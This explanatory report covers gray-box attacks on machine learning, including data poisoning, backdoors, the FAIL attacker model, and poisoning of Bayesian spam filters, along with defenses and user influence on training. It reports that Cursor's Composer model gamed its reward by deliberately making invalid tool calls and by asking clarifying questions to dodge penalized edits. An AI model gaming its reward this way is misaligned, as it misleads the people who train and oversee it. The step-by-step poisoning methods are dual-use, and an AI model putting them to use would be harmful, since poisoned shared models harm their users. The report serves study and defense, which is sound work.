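# Gray-box attacks on machine learning through user influence over training

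## Kinds of access an attacker can have

A gray-box attack on a machine-learning system is carried out by someone with partial access to it. This attacker has more access than an outsider who can only enter inputs and read outputs, but less than an insider who can inspect everything. Many people have partial access because machine-learning systems learn from examples, many of which come from the public. A spammer sends mail that a spam filter will later learn from, and a chatbot user clicks a thumbs-down that may be used to train the next version of the chatbot. Neither can see the system they are influencing. Other people have downloaded a complete model but have never seen the data it was trained on.

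### How training works

A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers (such as the pixels of a photo or codes for pieces of text), multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and puts out other numbers. The adjustable numbers inside the formula are its weights. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. It has 13 units and needs 42 weights plus 10 added constants, which people usually count as weights too. Large language models have billions of weights.

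Training is the process of setting the weights. The developer starts with random values and a set of N examples, each of which pairs an input x with a correct answer y. (In the animal sorter the answer "dog" is the vector (1, 0, 0).) For each input the network computes a prediction ŷ, and a function called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the answers. Donner and colleagues use the average squared error:

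L(W) = (1/N) × Σ |ŷ(xₙ, W) − yₙ|²

With the examples held fixed, the loss depends only on the weights W. Its gradient, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the downhill direction:

W(new) = W(old) − η × ∇L(W(old))

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. Computing the gradient over all N examples is slow, so each step normally uses a small random batch. The developer repeats the step until the loss stops falling much. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

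The loss doesn't depend on whether a label is true, so if an attacker adds bear photos labeled "dog", gradient steps will fit the weights to those photos as well. The gradient of a single squared-error term scales with the gap ŷ − y between the network's output and the label, so an example the network fits badly changes the weights much more than one it already fits well. An attacker who can see the weights can calculate this effect in advance, while one who can't has to estimate it, usually by training a substitute network.

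Developers train chatbots in several rounds. In the first, pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Preference tuning is a kind of fine-tuning that makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Lambert (2025) describes the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts with a model that can already follow a user's questions. The developer collects people's preferences between answers and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring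 answers more likely. Whoever supplies the preferences therefore influences the chatbot indirectly, through the reward model.

### White-box, black-box and gray-box

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box, black-box and gray-box attackers in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture (the layout of the layers) and training data. Few real attackers know that much, but developers test against such an attacker because it is the worst case. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers are everyone in between. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who has the model and its weights but not the training data.

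Definitions differ on whether someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download) has white-box or gray-box access. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on the privacy of training data, counts anyone with direct access to the weights as white-box. Under NIST's definition, a person who downloads the model is gray-box if the developer has kept the training data private.

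The term "gray-box" is ambiguous in other ways too. Privacy researchers mostly use it for attackers who have partial knowledge of a model and want to uncover its training data. For Salem and colleagues, this knowledge could be the architecture, some training settings, or the public model from which a developer fine-tuned the target. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) assumes a better-informed attacker, who knows the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset and has a stock of similar data. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) instead lets the attacker see the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. None of these attackers changes how the model is trained or what it is trained on.

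A second group of researchers uses "gray-box" for evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model misjudges it. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) saved checkpoints of a network during training, used them to craft altered images, and tried those images on the finished network. They called these "gray-box adversarial attacks" and used them to test and strengthen the network. Again, nobody tampered with the training data. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) uses the term for an attacker who has neither the victim's training data nor its prior (the assumptions about its parameters that the model starts from). This attacker never succeeded, at any strength of alteration, when the aim was to distort the model's whole range of predictions rather than only their average.

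Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) use "gray-box" in the sense closest to the one adopted here. *SoK*, their review of 183 papers on defenses against backdoors, classifies as gray-box anything that is neither white-box nor black-box. Its two examples are a defender who has a model's weights but cannot access its training data, and an attacker who can insert samples into part of the training data but controls neither the model nor the training procedure. Researchers testing GPT-4 have also applied the term to commercial interfaces that offer customers more than a chat window.

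In this report, "gray-box" covers any access between full access to a model's internals and access only to its inputs and outputs. The internals include the training data, as they do in NIST's usage. Any influence over training is enough to qualify, however indirect. A person who puts stickers on stop signs in the hope that photos of the signs will end up in a training set is therefore a gray-box attacker, though Abad and colleagues class this case as black-box.

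### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Two measures of its scale are the poison count, M, which is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison share, M/N, which is that number as a fraction of all the training data. A fixed count becomes a smaller share as the dataset grows, so an attack can look large by one measure and small by the other. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the weights directly.

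Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker supplies both the example and a false label. In a clean-label attack, someone else assigns the label, so the attacker has to find examples that do damage even when correctly labeled. Abad and colleagues consider clean-label attacks the more realistic threat and criticize defense papers for rarely testing against them.

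Some poisoning makes a model worse in general, or wrong about one chosen target. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch on an image or an odd phrase in a text. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker must influence both the training data and the input at the time of use, because the trigger has to appear in both.

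Researchers usually measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of test inputs for which the model produces the output the attacker wanted. For backdoors, Abad and colleagues divide the number of times the backdoor activates by the number of inputs containing the trigger. Studies of other attacks use different denominators, so two success rates are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

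### Sorting gray-box attackers

Gray-box attackers include both spammers and people with a complete model on their own machines. It helps to group them by what they can see, what they can change, and whether their changes reach a shared model that serves everyone or only a private copy that serves the person who trained it.

| Attacker | Can see | Can change | Where the change lands |
|---|---|---|---|
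| Sender of mail to a filter that keeps learning | Little or nothing | Some of the messages in the training data | Shared filter |
| Phone owner, where phones jointly train a model | The current weights | The update the phone sends back | Shared model |
| Chatbot user who rates answers | The answers | The ratings | Shared model |
| Author of public web pages | Nothing before release | A sliver of the pre-training text | Shared model |
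| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The answers | The fine-tuning data | Private copy |
| Person who downloads an open-weight model | All the weights | Any of the weights | Private copy, unless they republish it |

(A fine-tuning service is a provider's interface through which customers submit data and get back a fine-tuned model without seeing its weights.)

Who is harmed depends on which model the attacker changes. Poison in a shared model harms other users, who don't know it is there. A customer who fine-tunes a private copy gets the altered model back for their own use, and the usual worry is what they will do with a model that has lost its safeguards. Attackers also control different shares of the training data. The author of a web page contributes a tiny part of a dataset written mostly by other people, while a fine-tuning customer may have written every example.

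Most of the table describes people who can influence the training data but don't have the network, so they can affect the weights but can't calculate how the weights will change. The person with the open-weight model can compute any gradient but doesn't know what data the model was trained on, and if someone upstream planted a backdoor, they have no poisoned examples to inspect. Defenders are in this position as often as attackers, as Abad and colleagues' example of weights without data suggests. The phone owner can see the current weights and influence the next ones, but can't see other people's data.

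### The FAIL model

The labels "black-box" and "gray-box" say too little about how strong an attacker is. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, noticed that one paper's black-box attacker knew every feature the victim's model used, while another's had only the raw data. They proposed grading attackers on four dimensions, whose initials give the model its name:

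- **Features:** which of the attributes that the model takes as input does the attacker know about?
- **Algorithm:** how much does the attacker know about the learning method and its settings?
- **Instances:** which of the labeled training examples does the attacker have?
- **Leverage:** which features can the attacker actually modify?

The first three dimensions of FAIL measure what an attacker can see, and the fourth, leverage, measures what they can change. FAIL has no dimension for whether the change reaches a shared model or a private copy, since it assumes that the attacker is targeting someone else's system. It treats the number of poisoned examples as a separate limit.

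Suciu and colleagues' Android experiment shows how much a single dimension can matter. The attacker wants a malware detector to classify a malicious app as harmless. The detector, a rebuilt version of a published system called Drebin, is a linear classifier with 545,333 possible features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker can contribute apps to its training data but can't label them, because the labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines. So the attacker takes harmless apps that resemble the malicious one and adds a few of the malicious app's features to each. VirusTotal still labels most of them harmless. When the detector retrains, it treats those features as weaker evidence of malware and may classify the malicious app as harmless.

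The attacker first tests the attack on a substitute detector built from whatever they know, and goes ahead only if the test succeeds. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 such attacks, each limited to 425 poisoned apps, a poison share of 0.5%. The rates below are shares of all attempts.

| Attacker's limitation | Worked in rehearsal | Worked on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 50% | 50% |
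| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Has a tenth of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| Can modify only features from the app's manifest file | 32% | 32% |

Hiding 40% of the features from the attacker cut the real success rate from 50% to 12%. The attacker would not have expected this drop, because the rehearsed attacks succeeded more often than they did with full knowledge. Limited leverage had a milder effect, which the attacker could predict. Limits also add up. An attacker who was restricted to the manifest file and had only a tenth of the training data succeeded 16% of the time.

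I would not read this as a general ranking of the four dimensions, tempting as it is.

Suciu and colleagues' poisoning attack on an image classifier succeeded in 70% of attempts with white-box access, and in 70% to 78% when the attacker could alter only part of each picture. They explain that smaller alterations made the poisoned images less conspicuous and did less collateral damage. Leverage mattered much more for a system that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach, where the attack succeeded 5% of the time in the scenario with limited leverage and 63% of the time in the other scenario. Keeping features secret, or using a mix of data sources that no single outsider can alter, may protect one system well and another hardly at all, so developers have to measure the effect on their own system.

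## Why users have more say in how models are trained

People outside AI companies can influence training mainly by publishing text that developers collect, talking to a chatbot and rating its answers, uploading data to a fine-tuning service, or downloading a model's weights and training it themselves. Whether their control is growing depends on the method and on whether a small influence on a shared model counts as control.

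### Published text

There is now better evidence on published text because EU rules require all providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content (European Commission, *General FAQ*). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports training on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Some of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that the company also trains on posts from the social network X.

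Authors control what they write and, to some extent, whether a company may use it. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot, its web crawler, to respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. Someone who comments on another person's blog can't make that choice. SpaceXAI says it excludes posts by X users who have opted out from its training data. The developer gains a huge supply of text that it didn't have to commission, and that text changes the model all users share.

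A page of 1,000 tokens makes up less than one ten-billionth of GPT-6 Astra's training text, but a new page can reach a released model in three or four months. OpenAI's crawl ran until about May 2026, and the model went on sale in the EU on September 3.

Both companies also train on text their own models generated and on examples they pay people to write. Neither gives proportions, so it is hard to tell whether the public's share of the training data is growing or shrinking.

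### Conversations and ratings

OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to its policy *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off in their settings, but this only protects new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats. It trains on data from business customers, and from developers who call its models from their own software, only if they opt in.

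Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if the user had opted in, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage in AI model training*. Under the terms that took effect that month, it may train on them unless the user opts out. The company also extended how long it keeps new and resumed chats from 30 days to five years for users who allow training, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*. The period is still 30 days for users who don't. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training.

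The opt-out does not fully cover feedback. Open Terms Archive notes that Anthropic may still process material that users report through its feedback buttons, and Anthropic also keeps feedback for five years. A user who has opted out and later clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer may therefore be giving Anthropic material that their settings would otherwise have withheld.

SpaceXAI may train on conversations with its chatbot, Grok, unless users opt out. On the EU form, companies state whether they trained a model on interactions with that same model. SpaceXAI ticked yes. OpenAI ticked no, but reported using conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI probably answered no because the public hadn't used GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI was training it. In general, people who chat with a model are helping to train its successors.

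An opt-out is a coarse control because it only lets people decide whether to contribute. The company still decides which conversations to keep, how to filter them and what to reward. It also gains the most from this arrangement, because it sees real requests and reactions. Users benefit if the next model is better, whether or not they contributed.

Users may also share more than they realize. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), a security researcher reported in July 2026 that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. SpaceXAI promised to delete everything users had uploaded. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it added that the early beta had retained data by default, except for customers with a zero-retention agreement, and that it had now reversed this default.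 The dispute was about data collection and retention rather than training, but a company can only train on data it keeps.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Most chatbot companies release a new model every few months, so a user's reaction takes a long time to have any effect. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has cut the delay to hours.

It started with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer works and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion gets a quick verdict, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't. Cursor turns these verdicts into training through reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low one less likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show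 a suggestion only if the user's chance of accepting it, p, is at least 25%. It could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward makes no suggestion otherwise. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and depends partly on the size of the suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

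Each update is calculated on the assumption that the suggestions came from the current model. After an update, the old suggestions no longer meet that assumption, so Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint to users and collect fresh data before it can take another step. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Composer learned mainly in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that learns from real users instead:

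1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. It converts their reactions into reward signals.
3. It calculates from these signals how to adjust all the weights, and updates them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One of these, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers.
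5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The company A/B tested the result on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the baseline rates or the number of users, so it is hard to judge how much the first two gains matter in practice.

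Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second case was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too often, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if nothing had changed. Cursor's staff caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

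Both cases were accidents. The users were just trying to get their work done, and the fault lay in the rules Cursor used to turn their sessions into rewards. But any consistent pattern in the data will move the weights, whether it comes from a bug or from a group of users who have agreed to react in a certain way (a later section covers attacks through ratings). One user acting alone would probably have little effect, since Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and needs large batches. The short training cycle helps both attackers and defenders, because a bad update and its repair can each reach users the same day.

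Cursor's users now influence other models. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, but didn't mention whether the five-hour loop would continue. That same month, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, made by further training Grok 4.5 on data that included anonymized records of how people work in Cursor. Other developers can copy the loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of the documentation for a reinforcement-learning toolkit, explains how to build one from users' accepts and rejects.

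### Uploaded datasets and scoring programs

Customers of a fine-tuning service have much more control, but only over a private copy. OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By the following April, thousands of organizations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*. The appeal was largely economic. A customer who wants answers in a particular style can put instructions and examples into every prompt, but then pays for the model to process them every time. Fine-tuning builds the examples into the weights, so the customer pays for training once, sends shorter prompts, gets faster answers, and can use more examples than would fit in a prompt. The provider charges for both the training and the use of the finished model.

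In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the customer uploads questions with the answers they want. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer controls the reward by uploading prompts and a grader, a program that scores answers. According to OpenAI's guide, the platform generates several answers to each prompt and uses the grader's scores as rewards. In the guide's example, a model learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the model's verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") is correct, and the other half is a second model's rating of its explanation. The customer also chooses some training settings and can pause the job to test a checkpoint.

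So the customer writes the rule that decides what counts as good, whereas Cursor sets that rule in its own training loop. This also makes these services useful to attackers, as a later section describes.

OpenAI is now closing this channel. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page that OpenAI updated again in November 2026.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
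| July 2, 2026 | Nor can those that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model that the guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create new training jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | Shutdown date for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for customers' fine-tuned copies of them |

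A fine-tuned model is available only as long as its base model. A customer who finishes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on January 6 will have about eight days to use the result, unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity, as it does in some cases.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained its decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that its newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention misuse, and there is no good reason to read the closure as a defense against attacks rather than a response to the weaker economic case for fine-tuning. OpenAI also told customers that it wouldn't add new models to the platform during the wind-down, so they had to choose between an older model with their own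 training and a newer one without it.

Other companies have continued to offer fine-tuning. Google was still offering managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models in May 2026, Sawers reports, and Amazon was offering it for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, extended its service. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, promised more time to train the two models, but this offer also went only to customers who were already using them.

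Sawers reports a broader explanation of the closure from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss says a small elite, including Cursor, is training models more than ever, while everyone else now improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model without changing its weights. Arize profits from this second kind of work, as does Tessl, which published Sawers' article. But Voss's account is consistent with OpenAI's explanation and with what Cursor has been doing.

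### Downloaded weights

People who download an open-weight model don't depend on a provider to keep a training service running. They can train with any data and any reward, and only their own copy changes. The main obstacle is hardware cost. One technique, LoRA, lowers it by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added ones. Sawers points out that OpenAI's decision doesn't affect LoRA.

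Companies that give away a model's weights can earn money by helping people train it. Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company acknowledges that Inkling isn't the strongest model available, and is betting that businesses will prefer one they can customize. Anyone can download the weights, and customers can fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's training platform.

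Tinker lets users write the training loop without owning the computers that do the training. They choose how to pick each batch, how to calculate the loss and when to take a gradient step. OpenAI's customers could supply the data and the grader, but OpenAI ran the loop. Tinker's users are therefore closer to having white-box access than customers of an ordinary fine-tuning service, and when they train Inkling they can also inspect the original weights.

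Axios reports growing demand for open-weight models from companies that want a cheaper model they can train on their own data and run on computers they control. The best example of such customization is Cursor's Composer. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks. Composer 2.5, the successor, uses the same base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost $0.44 per task, while Anthropic's coding tool with Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting cost $4.14. Anthropic's tool would have cost less at a lower setting, but a more than ninefold difference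 is still a strong reason to customize.

Cursor may be moving away from open-weight models. When it presented Composer 2.5, the company said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power.

### Which channels are widening

User influence is growing most clearly through conversations and reactions. The change in Anthropic's default brought in people who had never made a choice about training, and Cursor's loop lets users' behavior affect the weights much faster. These changes mostly increase influence, but users still can't see the reward, and their only real decision is whether to take part.

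Users' influence through downloaded weights is growing too, and here they do gain control, though mainly those with the money and skill to train a large model. Tinker reduces how much of both they need. Users' influence through data uploaded to closed models is shrinking. OpenAI's exit doesn't end this option, but new customers have lost one large provider, and the reason OpenAI gave could apply to its competitors as their own models improve. It is unclear whether influence through published text is growing or shrinking, since site owners can block crawlers and developers don't disclose how much of their data still comes from the public.

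With these shifts, gray-box attackers have lost the ability to retrain closed models through OpenAI's self-serve platform, or will lose it in January, unless they already have a fine-tuned copy. But they now have more products through which they can try to influence a shared model, and with Cursor they might see the effect within a day.

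## Spam filters that learn from incoming mail

A spam filter that keeps learning has to get its examples of spam from spammers. CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, noted in a blog post that such filters are "trained by the bad guys". Spammers can't see what a filter has learned, and recipients decide which messages count as spam. But spammers choose the words in those messages, so they can change how the filter treats the same words in other people's mail.

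### How a filter scores words

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) described a filter that learns from its owner's mail. He trained it on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and it used each word's frequency in the two sets to estimate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and discarded no legitimate mail. Graham wanted every user to have their own filter and two delete buttons, one for spam and one for other mail, so that each deletion would add a training example. People call these filters Bayesian, after Bayes' rule, which Graham used to combine the words' probabilities.

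A simple formula for the word score comes from Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. Let b be the share of spam messages that contain the word, and g the share of legitimate messages that do. The score is

p = b / (b + g)

Suppose a word appears in 10 of a user's 1,000 legitimate messages and in none of their 1,000 spam messages. Then b = 0 and g = 0.01, so the score is 0. An attacker now sends 50 spam messages containing the word, and the user marks them as spam. That makes 1,050 spam messages, so b = 50/1,050 ≈ 0.048 and

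p = 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83

Only 50 of the 2,050 messages (2.4%) are attack messages, but a word that used to count in a message's favor now counts heavily against it. The attack was easy because the word was rare in legitimate mail. Ten attack messages would have raised its score to about 0.5. If the word had appeared in 300 of the legitimate messages, all 50 attack messages would have raised its score to only 0.14. CITP notes that an attacker does better with a word that is about to become common, such as the name of a person in the news.

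Robinson adds a correction for rare words, since a single spam message shouldn't give a new word a score of 1. The corrected score is

f = (s × x + n × p) / (s + n)

where n is the number of messages containing the word, x is the score assumed for an unknown word, and s is the weight of that assumption. With his suggested starting values of x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word in the example goes from 0.05 to 0.82, so the correction gives it hardly any protection.

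SpamBayes, a free filter that uses Robinson's method, combines the scores of up to 150 words per message and ignores words with scores near 0.5. The message's overall score is

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H is close to 0 if the message has many words typical of legitimate mail, and S is close to 0 if it has many words typical of spam. By default, SpamBayes accepts messages that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure".

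### Getting spam past the filter

The first attacks on these filters tried to get spam delivered. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two that he demonstrated in 2004 on POPFile, a Bayesian filter he had written. In the first, he added random words to a spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. In the second, he also included a hidden image that notified the sender if the message got through. He used these notifications to train a second filter, and after sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he found a small set of words that would get spam past POPFile.

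In this attack, the attacker built a rough copy of the user's POPFile filter, much as Suciu and colleagues' attacker practices on a substitute malware detector. The attack didn't depend on corrupting POPFile's training. It fails if the attacker gets no feedback, and Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, welcomed Microsoft's decision to have Outlook Express block images from senders outside the user's address book.

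Graham had argued that spammers couldn't guess the most useful innocent words because these differ from person to person. "Lisp", a programming language, worked almost like a password for sending mail to him. But Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, looked at the uncommon words near his own email address online and reported that about 40% were purely innocent. This method worked less well than the one with feedback, but the result suggests that a personal vocabulary gives limited protection to people who write in public.

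Graham-Cumming later tried an attack that does poison the filter. The formula for b divides by the total number of spam messages, so an attacker can lower the score of every spam word by inflating that total. He sent a test filter messages that each contained one made-up word. The filter classified them as spam and retrained itself on those labels. Its detection rate for real spam fell from 99.8% to under 97%, but this took 341,700 junk messages, or about 3,400 for each of the 101 spam messages that got through. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

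Regular retraining also helped. Graham-Cumming cites a 2005 study in which Lowd and Meek found that retraining stopped every attack they tried, even when the new training data was poisoned. Those attacks were meant to get spam through the filter, though, and an attacker who wants the filter to block legitimate mail needs it to retrain.

### Making the filter block legitimate mail

Graham considered losing a legitimate message ten times as bad as receiving a spam message. An attacker can cause such losses with a clean-label attack, by sending spam that contains ordinary words. The user correctly labels the messages as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

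In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) needed only three messages to make the spam filter POPFile block a legitimate message. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so they padded the spam with a thousand repeats of ordinary words from the legitimate message. POPFile let the spam through, but when the user corrected the mistake, it added all those repeats to its spam counts and then classified the legitimate message as spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested capping how often a word counts in one message, or ignoring common words altogether.

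*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that SpamBayes was vulnerable even though it counts a word only once per message, so repeating words doesn't help the attacker. The paper assumes that an organization uses one SpamBayes filter for everyone and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on all incoming mail. The attacker writes the body of each attack message but can't choose its headers, and the organization always labels these messages as spam.

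Nelson and colleagues worked out the best attack from two properties of the filter. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never makes a message containing it look less like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every word they can. An attacker who wants to block a particular message needs to include only the words in that message.

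The first strategy produces an indiscriminate attack, which Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack. They tested it on a collection of real company email to which other researchers had added spam. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The attack messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When 101 attack messages were added, making up 1% of the training data, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues don't state whether this figure includes messages labeled "unsure", which they consider nearly as bad for the user as those labeled "spam". An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The attack can also help someone who just wants spam delivered, since users may switch off a filter that misclassifies a third of their legitimate mail.

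The 1% figure understates how much of the training data the attacker wrote. At a poison share of 2%, the attack messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had written roughly 86% of the words in the training data. A limit on message length would catch this form of the attack, though Nelson and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt.

Their targeted version, the focused attack, is harder to spot. In their example, a contractor wants a client to miss competing bids, so he sends the client spam full of the competitors' names, products and employees. To test the attack, they added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, about 6% of the total (the paper says 16%, apparently a slip), and picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the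 targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it worked 32% of the time. Partial guesses are enough because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues' main defense, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
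2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with fresh samples, and average the results.
5. If the new message does significant harm, keep it out of the training data.

The training sets are tiny, so one bad message has a visible effect that it would not have among 10,000 messages. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two numbers identified every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam.

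The defense failed against the focused attack. A dictionary message raises the scores of words throughout the user's mail, including the test messages. A focused message raises the scores of words in an email that hasn't arrived yet, so accuracy on the test messages may not change at all. A bigger test set would help only if it contained messages similar to the target, and the defender doesn't know what the target is. (A later section covers defenses with mathematical guarantees.)

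Nelson and colleagues also let the filter set its own thresholds, because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter then never labeled legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack emails made up just 1% of the training mail, it labeled almost all the spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort most of it themselves.

### Poisoning attempts on Gmail

Spammers have also tried to poison deployed filters. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't report how far they shifted the filter. These were dirty-label attacks, unlike the ones on SpamBayes. A successful attack on a shared filter affects many users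 at once, whereas an attacker would have to poison Graham's personal filters one by one, but a shared filter also has far more honest training data to dilute the poison.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much one user or internet address can contribute to the training data. He would also run each new filter alongside the old one on the same mail to see what has changed, and release it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Like Nelson and colleagues' test messages, the fixed set can't reveal damage to how the filter classifies mail unlike anything in the set. Contribution limits avoid this problem, but attackers can get around them by using more accounts, which Bursztein says are routinely sold on black markets.

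### Beyond email

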